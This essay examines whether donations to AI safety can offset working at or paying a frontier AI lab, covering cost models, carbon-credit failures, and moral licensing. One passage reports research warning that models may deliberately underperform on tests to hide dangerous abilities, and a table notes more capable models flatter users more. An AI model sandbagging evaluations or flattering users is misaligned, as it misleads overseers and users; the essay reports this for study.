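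Jay Bailey promised to donate whatever he earned above the pay of a less lucrative job, which removes the personal gain. But if the money goes to a cause he values, he can still tell himself that the cause needs him to stay, a motive he wouldn't have if he burned the money.

The engineer would burn $300,000 of a $400,000 salary each year. At the invented rate from the previous section, where $20 given to AI safety averts a thousandth of a death, that money could have averted 15 deaths. Burning it makes sense only if keeping the motive would lead the engineer to make decisions that do even more harm. This is hard to believe of a junior programmer, but more plausible of a manager who helps decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

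Burning the money also conflicts with the package argument. That argument justifies the job by what the salary pays for, so the engineer has to spend the money on something valuable. But to keep the salary from swaying his judgement, he would have to spend that same money on something he doesn't care about. The better the package argument works for him, the stronger his reason to keep believing that the job is acceptable.

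Some employees don't think the money sways them much. One Anthropic employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity and expects to donate most of the rest. They considered irrevocably giving up all their shares, mainly because a visibly unbiased employee might be useful, but concluded that putting the money to good use was worth more. They may be right that the money doesn't sway them much, but Bailey believed the same about himself until he made his promise.

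### If the offset fails

Even if none of these defences works, and the engineer acts wrongly by working at the lab however much he gives, he may still be obliged to donate. John and colleagues similarly think that a passenger who has flown may still be obliged to pay for an offset.

The engineer would then have two duties: not to do the work, and to repair what he can if he does it. Donating fulfils only the second, so it doesn't justify another year at the lab. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist owes her the hospital bill, but paying a second bill in advance wouldn't entitle him to hit her again.

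The source of the money matters much less when a donation is meant to repair harm than when it is meant to make the harm permissible. Under the package argument, money the engineer could have donated anyway didn't count, because the good had to depend on the harm. But a debt can be paid out of any income, so his first $50,000 counts in full towards repair, unless he already owed it for some other reason.

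Making up for the danger from AI also has to start before anyone is hurt. The driver can wait to see what the cyclist's treatment costs, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to compensate. So the engineer has to pay for protection now, before he knows whether his contribution will do any harm.

It is less clear how much he owes. One measure is the danger he added, which he can only guess at. Another is what he gained. Courts sometimes make a wrongdoer hand over his profits even when they exceed the victim's loss, on the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong. By that measure, the engineer owes the $250,000 a year that the lab pays him above his other offer, which he can work out without estimating the probability of a disaster. Oddly, though, a volunteer who did the same work would owe nothing. The measure is more plausible as a minimum, with the engineer also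 owing whatever more is needed to remove the danger he added.

An engineer who believes his work was wrong may owe more than money. John and colleagues say one reason to show opposition to a harm you have caused is that it can be a first step towards organising against the practice. A private monthly donation doesn't do that. The engineer could say publicly that his work was wrong, support rules that would bind his own lab, or report dangerous practices that outsiders can't see.

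## How much safety would cancel a given amount of acceleration?

A donation has to avert at least as much expected harm as the contribution adds, but the examples so far have used invented numbers for both. In October 2025, Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore and pays for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, tried to replace them with estimates. He calculated that a subscriber should give 87 cents to AI safety charities for every dollar she pays a lab.

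### From a subscription to a donation

Dickens didn't estimate how much risk a dollar of lab spending adds. Instead, he estimated what share of all lab spending a subscription causes, and asked the subscriber to pay the same share of what it would cost to cancel the harm from all the labs together. The donation is

subscription × (valuation ÷ revenue) × (new spending ÷ valuation) × (cost of offsetting all labs ÷ spending by all labs).

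The first ratio, valuation to revenue, is included because revenue makes a lab more valuable to investors. Dickens used about 7, which was typical for startups in 2025. Anthropic had recently raised money at 36 times its revenue, but he thought the difference mostly reflected hopes for future products. The second ratio is the amount a lab raises as a share of its valuation, which he put at 5% to 20%. He expected frontier labs to spend $66 billion in 2026.

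The cost of offsetting all the labs was the hardest number to estimate. Dickens supposed that the AI safety field spent $30 million to $100 million a year, and that it would take 10 to 100 times as much, or $300 million to $10 billion, to cancel the labs' harm. He doubted that even the higher multiple would be enough if it all went to alignment research, so he assumed that some would pay for policy work and advocacy. He also admitted that money alone can't make AI safe.

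With mid-range estimates, the subscriber's $20 raises the lab's valuation by $140, which lets the lab raise and spend an extra $14. That is about one part in 4.7 billion of what all the labs spend. If cancelling the harm from all the labs costs $1.7 billion, she owes 37 cents, or about 2 cents per dollar she pays the lab.

Dickens ran the calculation with a range of values for each input, using Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain quantities. The median offset was 6 cents per dollar spent, and the mean was 87 cents. For a $20 monthly subscription, the median implies donating $1.20 a month and the mean about $17. He decided to give $240 a year, a dollar for every dollar he spent on Claude, because his model was imprecise and one to one was a round number. He remained undecided about whether moral offsetting makes sense at all.

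### Where the 87 cents comes from

If every input takes the highest value Dickens mentions, the donation is $1.09 per dollar. His mean of 87 cents isn't much lower, so it must depend on unlikely but very expensive cases. Multiplying several uncertain numbers often produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. If his results follow this distribution, with a median of 6 cents, the most expensive 5% of cases would contribute about three-quarters of the mean.

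The ranges in his explanation are too narrow to produce such a result. Treating each as a 90% interval, with 36 as the upper end for the valuation ratio, gives a mean of about 4.5 cents, so the distributions in his code must include values well outside these ranges. Most of an 87-cent payment would therefore cover possibilities that his explanation doesn't describe.

The figure for lab spending also has a small discrepancy. Dickens counted $63 billion raised by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, assumed that these companies accounted for half of all spending, and expected the money to last 18 months. That works out to $84 billion a year, not $66 billion. Using the higher figure lowers the donation by about a fifth.

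More importantly, the model leaves out the subscription payment itself. It counts the money that investors add because revenue has grown, but the lab can also spend the revenue. We can estimate how much is left to spend from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing too. Adding 66 cents to the 70 cents from investors in the middling case nearly doubles the donation, to about 4 cents per dollar.

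These figures are averages, but the subscriber needs to know the effect of her own dollar. A subscriber who uses the chatbot all day may cost more to serve than she pays. One more dollar of revenue doesn't necessarily raise a lab's value by $7, even if startups are worth seven times their revenue on average.

It is also unclear whether a lab with more money would spend more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. According to the filing, the company didn't have enough computing power to meet customer demand. If Anthropic is short of chips rather than cash, another $20 may change little for now. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, more than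 twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic will need a lot more money to pay for them, and a subscription could then matter more than it does today.

### The same model with 2026 figures

Dickens's estimate of the safety budget was too low even for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that one research nonprofit had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, as much as the low end of his range for the whole field. The funding listed in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, totals about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

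The 2026 total is rough. It counts some money twice because one funder gives to another, and more than half of it is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has allocated to catastrophic risks of all kinds. But it leaves out what labs spend on their own safety research.

Anthropic's accounts provide a starting point for estimating lab spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that is a non-cash charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation, according to Financial Express. The operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, so operating costs were about $17 billion, or $34 billion a year. If Anthropic accounts for a quarter of spending by all frontier labs, the total is $136 billion a year, about twice Dickens's figure.

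The table uses his middling values for the other inputs.

| Version of the model | Lab spending | Cost of offsetting all labs | Donation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's middling inputs | $66 billion | $1.7 billion | 2 cents |
| With the subscription payment included | $66 billion | $1.7 billion | 4 cents |
| With 2026 lab spending as well | $136 billion | $1.7 billion | 2 cents |
| With the 2026 safety budget as well | $136 billion | $58.5 billion | 59 cents |

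The required donation halves when lab spending doubles, because the model divides a fixed cost among more dollars. It then rises more than thirtyfold when the safety budget grows, because Dickens set the cost of offsetting at a multiple of that budget. Both results look wrong, since labs that spend more should do more harm, and the cost of undoing that harm shouldn't rise just because donors give more.

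Keeping the original cost doesn't help much. If $300 million to $10 billion a year were enough to cancel the labs' harm, the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 might already be enough, since it is about six times the low end of that range. Dickens doesn't seem to believe this, because he wrote in Philosophical Multicore in August 2026 that he still thought frontier AI development should pause.

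There is a way to make sense of both results, however. Suppose that each doubling of lab spending brings dangerous capabilities forward by the same amount, and that each doubling of safety spending removes the same amount of risk. An extra dollar then achieves less on either side as the total on that side grows. The donation needed for each dollar a lab spends becomes

*q* × *F* ÷ *S*,

where *F* is safety spending, *S* is lab spending, and *q* is the harm from doubling lab spending divided by the good from doubling safety spending. If *S* goes up, the labs do more harm in total, but one more dollar adds less to it, so it is cheaper to offset. If *F* goes up, the best safety projects already have money, so the next donor has to give more to achieve as much.

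With the 2026 figures, *F* ÷ *S* is about 1 in 74. If doubling lab spending does as much harm as doubling safety spending does good, the donation is 1.4 cents per dollar. If it does ten times as much harm, the donation is 14 cents, and at a hundred times, it is $1.36. This version depends on *q*, which nobody has measured, but a contributor can at least ask whether she would accept a doubling of the labs' budgets in return for a doubling of the safety budget.

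### Pricing months and risk

A more direct method starts from what acceleration does. The donation needed for each dollar of lab spending is

*m* × *r* ÷ *s*,

where *m* is the number of months by which that dollar brings dangerous capabilities forward, *r* is the risk of catastrophe that each month adds, and *s* is the risk that a dollar of safety work removes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an extra $100 billion of lab spending brings capabilities forward by one month, that losing a month of preparation raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and that $1 billion of safety work lowers it by the same amount. Then $1 billion of safety work offsets $100 billion of lab spending, or one cent per dollar. The subscriber would owe 20 cents a month, or slightly more if her $20 also attracts investors' money.

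| Change to the example | Donation per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 1 cent |
| A month costs the labs $10 billion | 10 cents |
| A month adds a full percentage point of risk | 10 cents |
| Removing 0.1 points of risk takes $10 billion | 10 cents |
| All three | $10 |
| All three inputs wrong by a factor of ten in the other direction | 0.001 cents |

Estimates of quantities like these can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the answers in the table differ by a factor of a million. Some evidence narrows the range of plausible values for the first two inputs.

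Labs spend $136 billion a year, or about $11 billion for each month of progress. If extra money worked as well as current spending, an extra month of progress would cost $11 billion and the donation would be about 9 cents. Extra money probably works less well, because it can't instantly produce more experienced researchers and because labs order chips long before they use them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one lab's next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which also suggests that a whole month is expensive.

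Published views differ widely on how much risk a month of acceleration adds. Amodei hopes that one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the danger. If two more years cut the risk from 20% to 10%, each month of acceleration would add about 0.4 percentage points, and the donation would be 4 cents instead of one. People who agree with Barnett that acceleration is good would set the donation at zero.

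Getting AI sooner also has benefits. By Bostrom's method, with actual death rates, waiting is worthwhile for people alive today only if each month of delay lowers a 20% risk by at least about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who counts only those people could subtract this from the 0.1 points in the example, which reduces the net harm of a lost month to 0.06 points and the donation to 0.6 cents. Someone who also counts future generations would subtract almost nothing.

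The effect of safety spending is the hardest of the three to check, because no one can observe how likely a catastrophe would have been without it. The example implies that all the giving expected in 2026 lowers the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. By Dickens's figures, if the labs' harm is a 20% risk of catastrophe and $10 billion cancels it, each $1 billion removes 2 percentage points, twenty times as much as in the example. Both estimates assume that the money isn't wasted.

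The formula also applies to the engineer, though the result depends on how he measures his contribution. A month has about 730 hours, so with the example's numbers, offsetting one hour of acceleration costs $1.4 million. If he gets a large training run started a day early, and this brings dangerous capabilities forward by an hour or two, he would have to donate several times his $400,000 salary to offset it.

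But by the same numbers, an hour costs the labs $137 million, or the yearly pay of about 340 such engineers. If the engineer contributes only what his salary normally buys, he is responsible for about 11 seconds and owes $4,000. He could owe much more if he is unusually productive, because labs don't pay their staff the full value of their work.

### What lab staff should give

People in the LessWrong discussion about offset pledges suggested much larger donations. One participant guessed that lab employees would have to give around 100% of their salaries on average, with a lot of variation between jobs. This participant thought a unit of safety probably does 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm, but that safety is hard to buy with money. These guesses are consistent only if a unit of safety costs about 20 times as much as a unit of capabilities. Donating 100% of salary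 is a hundred times the one cent per dollar in the example, and neither number is based on measurement.

The engineer needs a quarter of his salary to live on, so if the guess is right for him, he can't fully offset his work from his pay.

The person who proposed the pledge preferred 10%, because labs seemed to be spending about $1,000 on capabilities for every $1 anyone spent on safety, and giving a tenth would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. The 1,000 to 1 ratio is close to Dickens's figures from 2025, since $66 billion is between 660 and 2,200 times his safety budget. With the 2026 totals, the ratio is 74 to 1. Narrower definitions of safety would make it higher, but with the 2026 safety total, lab spending would have to reach $1.85 trillion for the ratio to return to 1,000 to 1.

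Even if everyone at the labs gave a tenth of their salary, the ratio wouldn't fall to 10 to 1 without other donors, because most of the labs' spending doesn't go to employees. Computing power and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. If all the rest had gone to salaries, which it didn't, a tenth of it would still have been less than 5% of total operating costs, a ratio of about 21 to 1.

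A spending ratio also can't show whether the harm has been cancelled. Two labs could each spend $10 on capabilities for every $1 on safety, and one could be far more dangerous because its safety research doesn't work. At most, the ratio is a target that many people can agree on, which is how Ladish defended matching his subscription with an equal donation.

### When money doesn't convert

Some participants rejected the idea of calculating an offset. One argued that there is no clean way to offset, because some harms are very hard or impossible to express in dollars and some kinds of help can't replace what other actions damage.

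In the LessWrong discussion *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one writer argues that money isn't the main bottleneck in reducing the danger from AI, and that clear thinking about the problem and the ability to coordinate people towards the right goals are scarcer. If so, doubling the grants may not produce twice as much good research, since the same few people have to supervise it.

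This concern matters more as donations grow. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) asks how much new money could reach the field over the next decade and how much of it the field could use well. He starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would have twice the money it expects in 2026. Offsetting would then get more expensive unless the number of capable researchers and organisers grew too.

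But money can help train those people, and the writer who doubts that money is the bottleneck also mentions projects that could start or hire sooner with more of it. A shortage of people therefore makes *s* smaller and harder to estimate, but not zero. If experienced supervisors are scarce, the engineer might also do more good by becoming one than by donating.

The other part of the objection remains even if donations can do a lot of good. A translator losing her living to AI is very different from a stranger becoming slightly less likely to die in a pandemic, and there may be no exact rate at which the benefit makes up for the harm. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common scale measures them both.

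One sign of this is that a small improvement doesn't settle the comparison. Suppose the subscriber can't say whether the good from a $100 donation to pandemic prevention outweighs her share of the translator's loss. If the two were exactly equal, a $101 donation would outweigh the loss. If she still can't say whether $101 is enough, it seems that neither is greater and that they aren't equal either.

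Incommensurable harms and benefits can still be compared in some cases. A donation that prevented a pandemic would clearly do more good than one translator's loss does harm, and a donation of one cent probably wouldn't. Between them is a range of donations for which neither answer is right. A cautious donor could give enough to be clearly above that range, though someone who thinks the translator has a right to compensation would say that no amount given to others is a substitute.

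The problem is much smaller when the contribution and the donation affect the same catastrophe. In the formula, *r* and *s* are both probabilities of one event, so the donor doesn't have to decide how many jobs are worth a life. She still lacks evidence about the probabilities. Confusing this lack of evidence with the difficulty of comparing different harms can make offsetting look either too hopeless or too easy. Better evidence could narrow the range of estimates for *s*, but it couldn't establish exactly how much reduction in pandemic risk would make up for the loss of a translator's career.

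### The mean or the median?

A subscriber who accepts Dickens's model still has to choose between the median, 6 cents, and the mean, 87 cents. If the results are lognormal, the median gives her an even chance of having paid enough, and the mean gives her about a seven-in-eight chance. A small chance of a very large harm can add a great deal to the *expected* harm, but whether paying the mean is the right way to cancel that expected harm depends on what she is uncertain about.

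Suppose first that the uncertainty is about the harm. Her dollar adds either 1 unit of danger or 100, with equal probability, and a safety charity removes 100 units per dollar. To offset the harm, she needs to give either 1 cent or $1. The mean of these, about 50 cents, is the right amount to give, because it removes about 50 units, which is what her dollar adds on average.

Now suppose the uncertainty is about the charity. Her dollar adds 1 unit of danger, and the charity removes either 1 unit per dollar or 100. Again she needs to give either $1 or 1 cent, and the mean is about 50 cents. But 2 cents is enough to cancel the expected harm, because the charity removes about 50 units per dollar on average. If it removes only 1 unit per dollar, her 2 cents falls far short, but if it removes 100, she removes twice as much danger as she added.

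The right amount is therefore the expected harm of the subscription divided by the expected benefit of a donated dollar. This can be very different from the average of the donations she might need. In a lognormal version of Dickens's results, the right amount would be 87 cents if all the uncertainty were about the harm, but less than half a cent if all of it were about what safety spending achieves. His least certain input, the cost of offsetting all the labs, combines both kinds of uncertainty, so his results alone don't show where the donation should fall between these figures.

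Expected values suit people who defend offsetting *ex ante*. Someone who thinks an offset must succeed would want a high chance of having done enough, and so would pay the 87 cents or more. Someone who thinks harming counts *k* times as much as helping would also multiply the amount by *k*.

The subscriber can easily afford to be cautious. Donating a dollar for every dollar she spends on her subscription, as Dickens does, would cost her $20 a month, and that ratio is well above most of the estimates here. The choice of estimate matters more for the engineer, because the difference between donating 1% and 100% of his salary is $396,000 a year. He also has an obvious interest in believing the lower figure.

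## Do safety donations deliver what they are meant to buy?

A subscriber who has decided how much to give still depends on a charity to turn her money into less danger. Buyers of carbon credits depend on project developers in the same way, and researchers have checked what many of those developers delivered. Each credit should stand for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project removes from the air or keeps out of it. Four tests carry over to AI:

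- **Additionality.** The project would not have happened without the payment.
- **Leakage.** The project must not simply move the harm somewhere else.
- **Permanence.** The benefit has to last as long as the harm it should cancel.
- **Measurement.** Somebody has to be able to check how much good the project did.

### How carbon credits fared

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, pooled 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. Most of the studies compared projects with similar land, households or power plants outside the credit schemes. Probst and colleagues divided the reductions these studies found by those the developers had claimed.

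| Type of project | Share of claimed reductions that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying waste SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Supplying efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

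Developers had received 972 million credits for these types of project, and 812 million of them, about five in six, probably didn't represent any real reduction.

Forest conservation projects show how hard it is to check whether offsets work. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) studied 27 projects in six countries. They estimated how much deforestation would have occurred at each site without the project by combining unprotected areas that had lost trees at a similar rate before it began. Only six of the 26 sites they could evaluate showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. The 18 projects with enough published data to assess their credits had expected to generate up to 89 million carbon credits by 2020, but only 5.5 million, or about 6%, would have represented additional emission reductions.

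*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) disputes this result. West and colleagues themselves mention a study that found deforestation of 0.2% a year inside projects and 0.4% in comparable areas. That is a real benefit, though much smaller than the developers claimed. Two members of West's team also worked on the Probst paper, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

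*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a wider review, found that the most widely used offset programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. In the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed 25 years and most should be phased out*, Lezak blames "systematic, deep-seated problems" rather than a few bad projects. Two of the problems are that offset developers choose and pay their own auditors, and that many companies want cheap credits and gain little from buying good ones. A subscriber who fears AI has a better motive to check whether her donation works, because she wants the danger to fall, than an engineer who mainly wants a clear conscience and may not look so closely.

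### Would somebody else have paid?

A large funder such as Coefficient Giving may be ready to cover whatever a safety charity can't raise elsewhere. If so, the subscriber's $20 saves the funder $20, and her gift in effect pays for the project the funder chooses next. If that project does half as much good with the money as the charity would have, her gift does half as much good too. If the funder spends the money on a different cause, her gift may do nothing for the people she has endangered.

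Wind farms failed this test because credits brought in little money compared with electricity sales, so the credits rarely affected whether anyone built the turbines. The subscriber's $240 a year looks just as small next to the $30 million that FAR.AI secured in 2025. She could reply that a small payment has a small chance of changing a decision, such as whether to hire another researcher. But then she has to reason the same way about her payments to the lab. She can't say that $20 is too little to affect the lab and also count on it to affect the charity, although it is more likely to affect a charity with $30 million than a lab with over $100 billion in the bank.

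American forest projects failed for a different reason. Landowners received credits for cutting fewer trees than the regional average, but many of those who joined had already been cutting less than average for decades. A donation to a safety charity with a strong record may likewise fund work that would have happened anyway, because such charities attract other donors. Malte Toetzke, one of Probst's co-authors, told the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) that credits can be an important investment in projects that are hard to finance any other way. The equivalent in AI safety might be a new researcher, or a group too small for a foundation to assess. However, some projects lack money because experts have judged them weak.

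Funding safety work inside a frontier lab is even riskier, because the lab might have paid for that work itself. The donation would then free the same amount of money for making models more capable.

A donor can claim too much credit even for a gift that made a difference. Suppose a project needs $100,000 and two donors each give half. Both can truthfully say that the project wouldn't have happened without them, but if each counts all the good it does against her own contribution to faster AI development, they have counted the same good twice.

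### Safety work that speeds up AI

When one landowner stops selling timber, the timber company can buy from another, so logging moves elsewhere. Romm and colleagues report that estimates of this leakage are typically above 70% and can exceed 100%, whereas California's programme assumes 20%. At 70%, a buyer needs more than three times as many credits as it would with no leakage, and if leakage exceeds 100%, buying more credits increases total emissions.

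Safety research can speed up AI development by making AI products more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using people's ratings. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, reasoned that the simplest plans for aligning AI rely on people judging what a model does, and that researchers had to get a basic version working before they could study how it fails.

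*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that RLHF did little to speed up AI, because labs could get nearly the same results from imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, and other people would have developed RLHF eventually. It also argues that safety researchers probably caused only a small part of the field's progress, since they were a small part of the field.

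A critic answered that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because its chat format was free and convenient, and because the public hadn't noticed how good the models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

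Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic counted $200–500 billion a year in AI investment, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building general AI.

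In the previous section's example, $1 billion of safety work offsets a month of acceleration. At that rate, offsetting one to four weeks would cost roughly $230 million to $920 million. RLHF accounts for only part of that speed-up, and Christiano would say a small part, but a safety method may need to provide as much benefit as hundreds of millions of dollars of safety work to make up for a modest speed-up.

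Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that the timing of a development matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that neither possibility settles the matter. But a donor who funds similar work has to treat both effects alike, so she can't claim all of its safety benefits while excusing the speed-up because somebody else would have caused it.

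### Will the work last?

Baras noted that trees release their carbon when they rot, and fires can release it even sooner. Few tree-planting organisations seem to check whether their trees survive. Romm and colleagues cite a review of 174 organisations that had planted more than a billion trees. Only 18% of the organisations mentioned any monitoring after planting, and eight organisations discussed how many trees survived.

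A safety method needs to last for years, not the centuries expected of a forest carbon offset, but AI models change much faster than forests. Suppose a method that works on one generation of models has an even chance of working on the next. If dangerous models are three generations away, a method that works today has a one-in-eight chance of working on them.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes a disagreement that partly determines how pessimistic a donor should be. Some people think that problems such as deception appear only in the most capable models and that some safety techniques work only on those models, so research on weaker models has limited value. Others think researchers can make significant advances without the newest models. A donor who holds the first view has a reason to fund people with access to the most capable models, but this may bring her closer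 to the labs whose progress she fears.

Work can also be useful after people stop using it. Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems once people could no longer judge the consequences of a model's actions, and he meant them as a step towards better methods. A donation that funds a researcher's training may be useful long after her first project is obsolete.

### There is no tonne of safety

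Carbon markets failed to count offsets reliably even though they had an agreed unit. AI safety has neither an agreed unit nor an equivalent of the unprotected forests that West and colleagues used for comparison.

Researchers often use standard sets of tests, called benchmarks, instead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure more than general ability. They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings.

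| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 62–79% |
| Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 82%. A donor who paid for work to raise scores on misconceptions might have seen the same gains without donating, by waiting for the next model. The negative figure means that more capable models flattered users more, so reducing flattery would need separate work.

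These correlations show that a better score can come from a more capable model, and that researchers who aim only for the score may end up doing capabilities work. They don't prove that safety research speeds up capabilities. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be a poor one.

The models in that study are old now, and newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) covers up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and four benchmarks for AI agents. One estimate, linking scores on a benchmark called R-Judge to misalignment, fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when the sample grew from 18 models to 25, so the result depends a good deal on which models researchers include. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that models may also deliberately do badly on a test to hide dangerous abilities. It proposes measuring how much harm people can do with a model's help, instead of testing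 the model alone.

People also have to decide what counts as safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is far more capable than GPT-2 but may be less safe because it could help someone design a weapon. A donor could reasonably count it as progress if a new model refuses dangerous requests more often, but someone else could point out that the older model couldn't have fulfilled them.

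### When one mistaken view guides both choices

A donation that fails these tests is usually worth less than it seems, but a donation can also do harm. The donor is then unsure whether her gift helps or harms, just as she is about her contribution to faster AI development, and both may prove harmful together.

Suppose the engineer joined his lab because he thinks a careful lab makes disaster less likely, and he donates to research that such a lab can use. If he is wrong, his job adds danger and his donation may help the lab develop AI faster. He could instead donate to a campaign to slow AI down. The table uses invented units of danger and assumes a 50% chance that he is right.

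| | If he is right | If he is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| His job | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Research gift | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Campaign gift | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Job and research gift | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Job and campaign gift | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Either gift cancels the average danger from his job, but the research gift helps if his job needed no offset and makes matters worse if it did. This is why one participant in the discussion of lab pledges thought that donating to one's own approach compounds the harm.

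The campaign gift also protects him better against overconfidence. If his chance of being right is really 30%, the job and the research gift together add 1.6 units of danger on average, while the job and the campaign gift add 0.4. He can get similar protection by asking someone who thinks he shouldn't work at the lab to choose the charity.

### Research, policy or a slowdown?

No kind of safety donation does well on all four tests.

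| Test | Technical research | Policy work | Advocacy for slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would others have paid? | Often, including the labs | Sometimes, though many foundations avoid lobbying | Labs have little reason to |
| Where can the benefit leak? | Into more useful products | To countries without the rules | To labs that don't slow down |
| How long does it last? | As long as it works on new models | Until governments repeal or stop enforcing the rules | As long as labs hold back, though research done in the extra time remains |
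| What can anyone check? | How models behave in tests | Whether rules pass and labs obey them | Whether labs slow down, but rarely why |

Advocacy for slowing AI development has an advantage as an offset for acceleration, because it helps exactly when the contributor has something to offset. Even then, a campaign can backfire, for example by persuading only the most careful labs to slow down. Christiano warns that holding back can create an overhang, in which progress is slower now but faster and more abrupt later. A campaign to slow development also earns little credit under Barry and Cullity's theory.

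Technical research can achieve more, but it carries the greatest risk of making products more attractive. Defensive work, such as fixing software flaws, carries less of this risk because it protects people without making any model more useful, though it can still help attackers who learn from the same tools. The engineer who trusts careful labs is biased towards research his employer would welcome, so defence and advocacy are better choices for him. Someone who campaigns for a pause and pays for a chatbot has the opposite bias, and might do better to fund technical research.

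### Give more, or give more widely?

A natural reply is that uncertainty is a reason to give more, not to give nothing. Suppose the subscriber thinks that half of her gift pays for work that wouldn't have happened anyway, that 30% of the benefit leaks away, and that the work has an even chance of lasting long enough. The share she can count on is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 17.5%.

She would then have to give about $114 to get the result she had expected from $20. By the same reasoning, a traveller would buy six carbon credits for each tonne if only one in six were real.

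Multiplying a gift works only if the extra money buys more of something that helps. Six worthless wind credits still offset nothing, and giving six times as much to research that does harm on balance does six times the harm. So the subscriber should first ask whether her gift does good on average, and only then how much to multiply it.

Spreading the money protects her better against total failure. If she funds five projects that each have an even chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that none works is one in 32. If all five succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption about AI, the chance is one in two. She therefore gains more from funding people who disagree with one another than from adding a fifth charity that shares the outlook of the other four. But some of the money will then go to projects she thinks are weaker, and two gifts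 can work against each other if one helps a lab and the other tries to stop it.

The subscriber can also reduce the amount she needs to offset. In 2022, a United Nations expert group advised companies to cut their own emissions deeply and to use only permanent removals for what was left. She could similarly cancel or move to a cheaper plan, and donate to offset the remainder. The lab would then receive less money whether or not any charity succeeds.

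Romm and colleagues suggest another option, called a contribution claim, for valuable conservation and energy projects. A company pays for the work and says so, but doesn't claim to have cancelled any emissions. A subscriber could give to AI safety on the same terms. She wouldn't need to show that her donation removes as much danger as her subscription adds, but she couldn't use it to show that the subscription is permissible.

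## Does offsetting lead people to do more harm?

Even if a charity delivers everything it promises, its donors may go on to do more harm. Suppose the subscriber starts giving $20 a month and feels so much better about using her chatbot that she moves from the $20 plan to a $200 one. If her gift exactly cancelled the harm from the old plan, and harm rises in proportion to spending, the same gift cancels only a tenth of the harm from the new plan.

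Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave worse because they have done, or planned, something good. They have proposed two explanations:

- **Credit.** A good deed is like a deposit in a bank account, and a bad deed is a withdrawal. The subscriber knows that the bigger plan does more harm, but feels she has earned it.
- **Credentials.** A good deed is evidence of good character, which changes how later acts look. Someone who pays for AI safety is surely not reckless, so her upgrade must be a sensible choice.

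Credit runs out as people spend it. Credentials can last, but they help only when the later act is open to an innocent reading.

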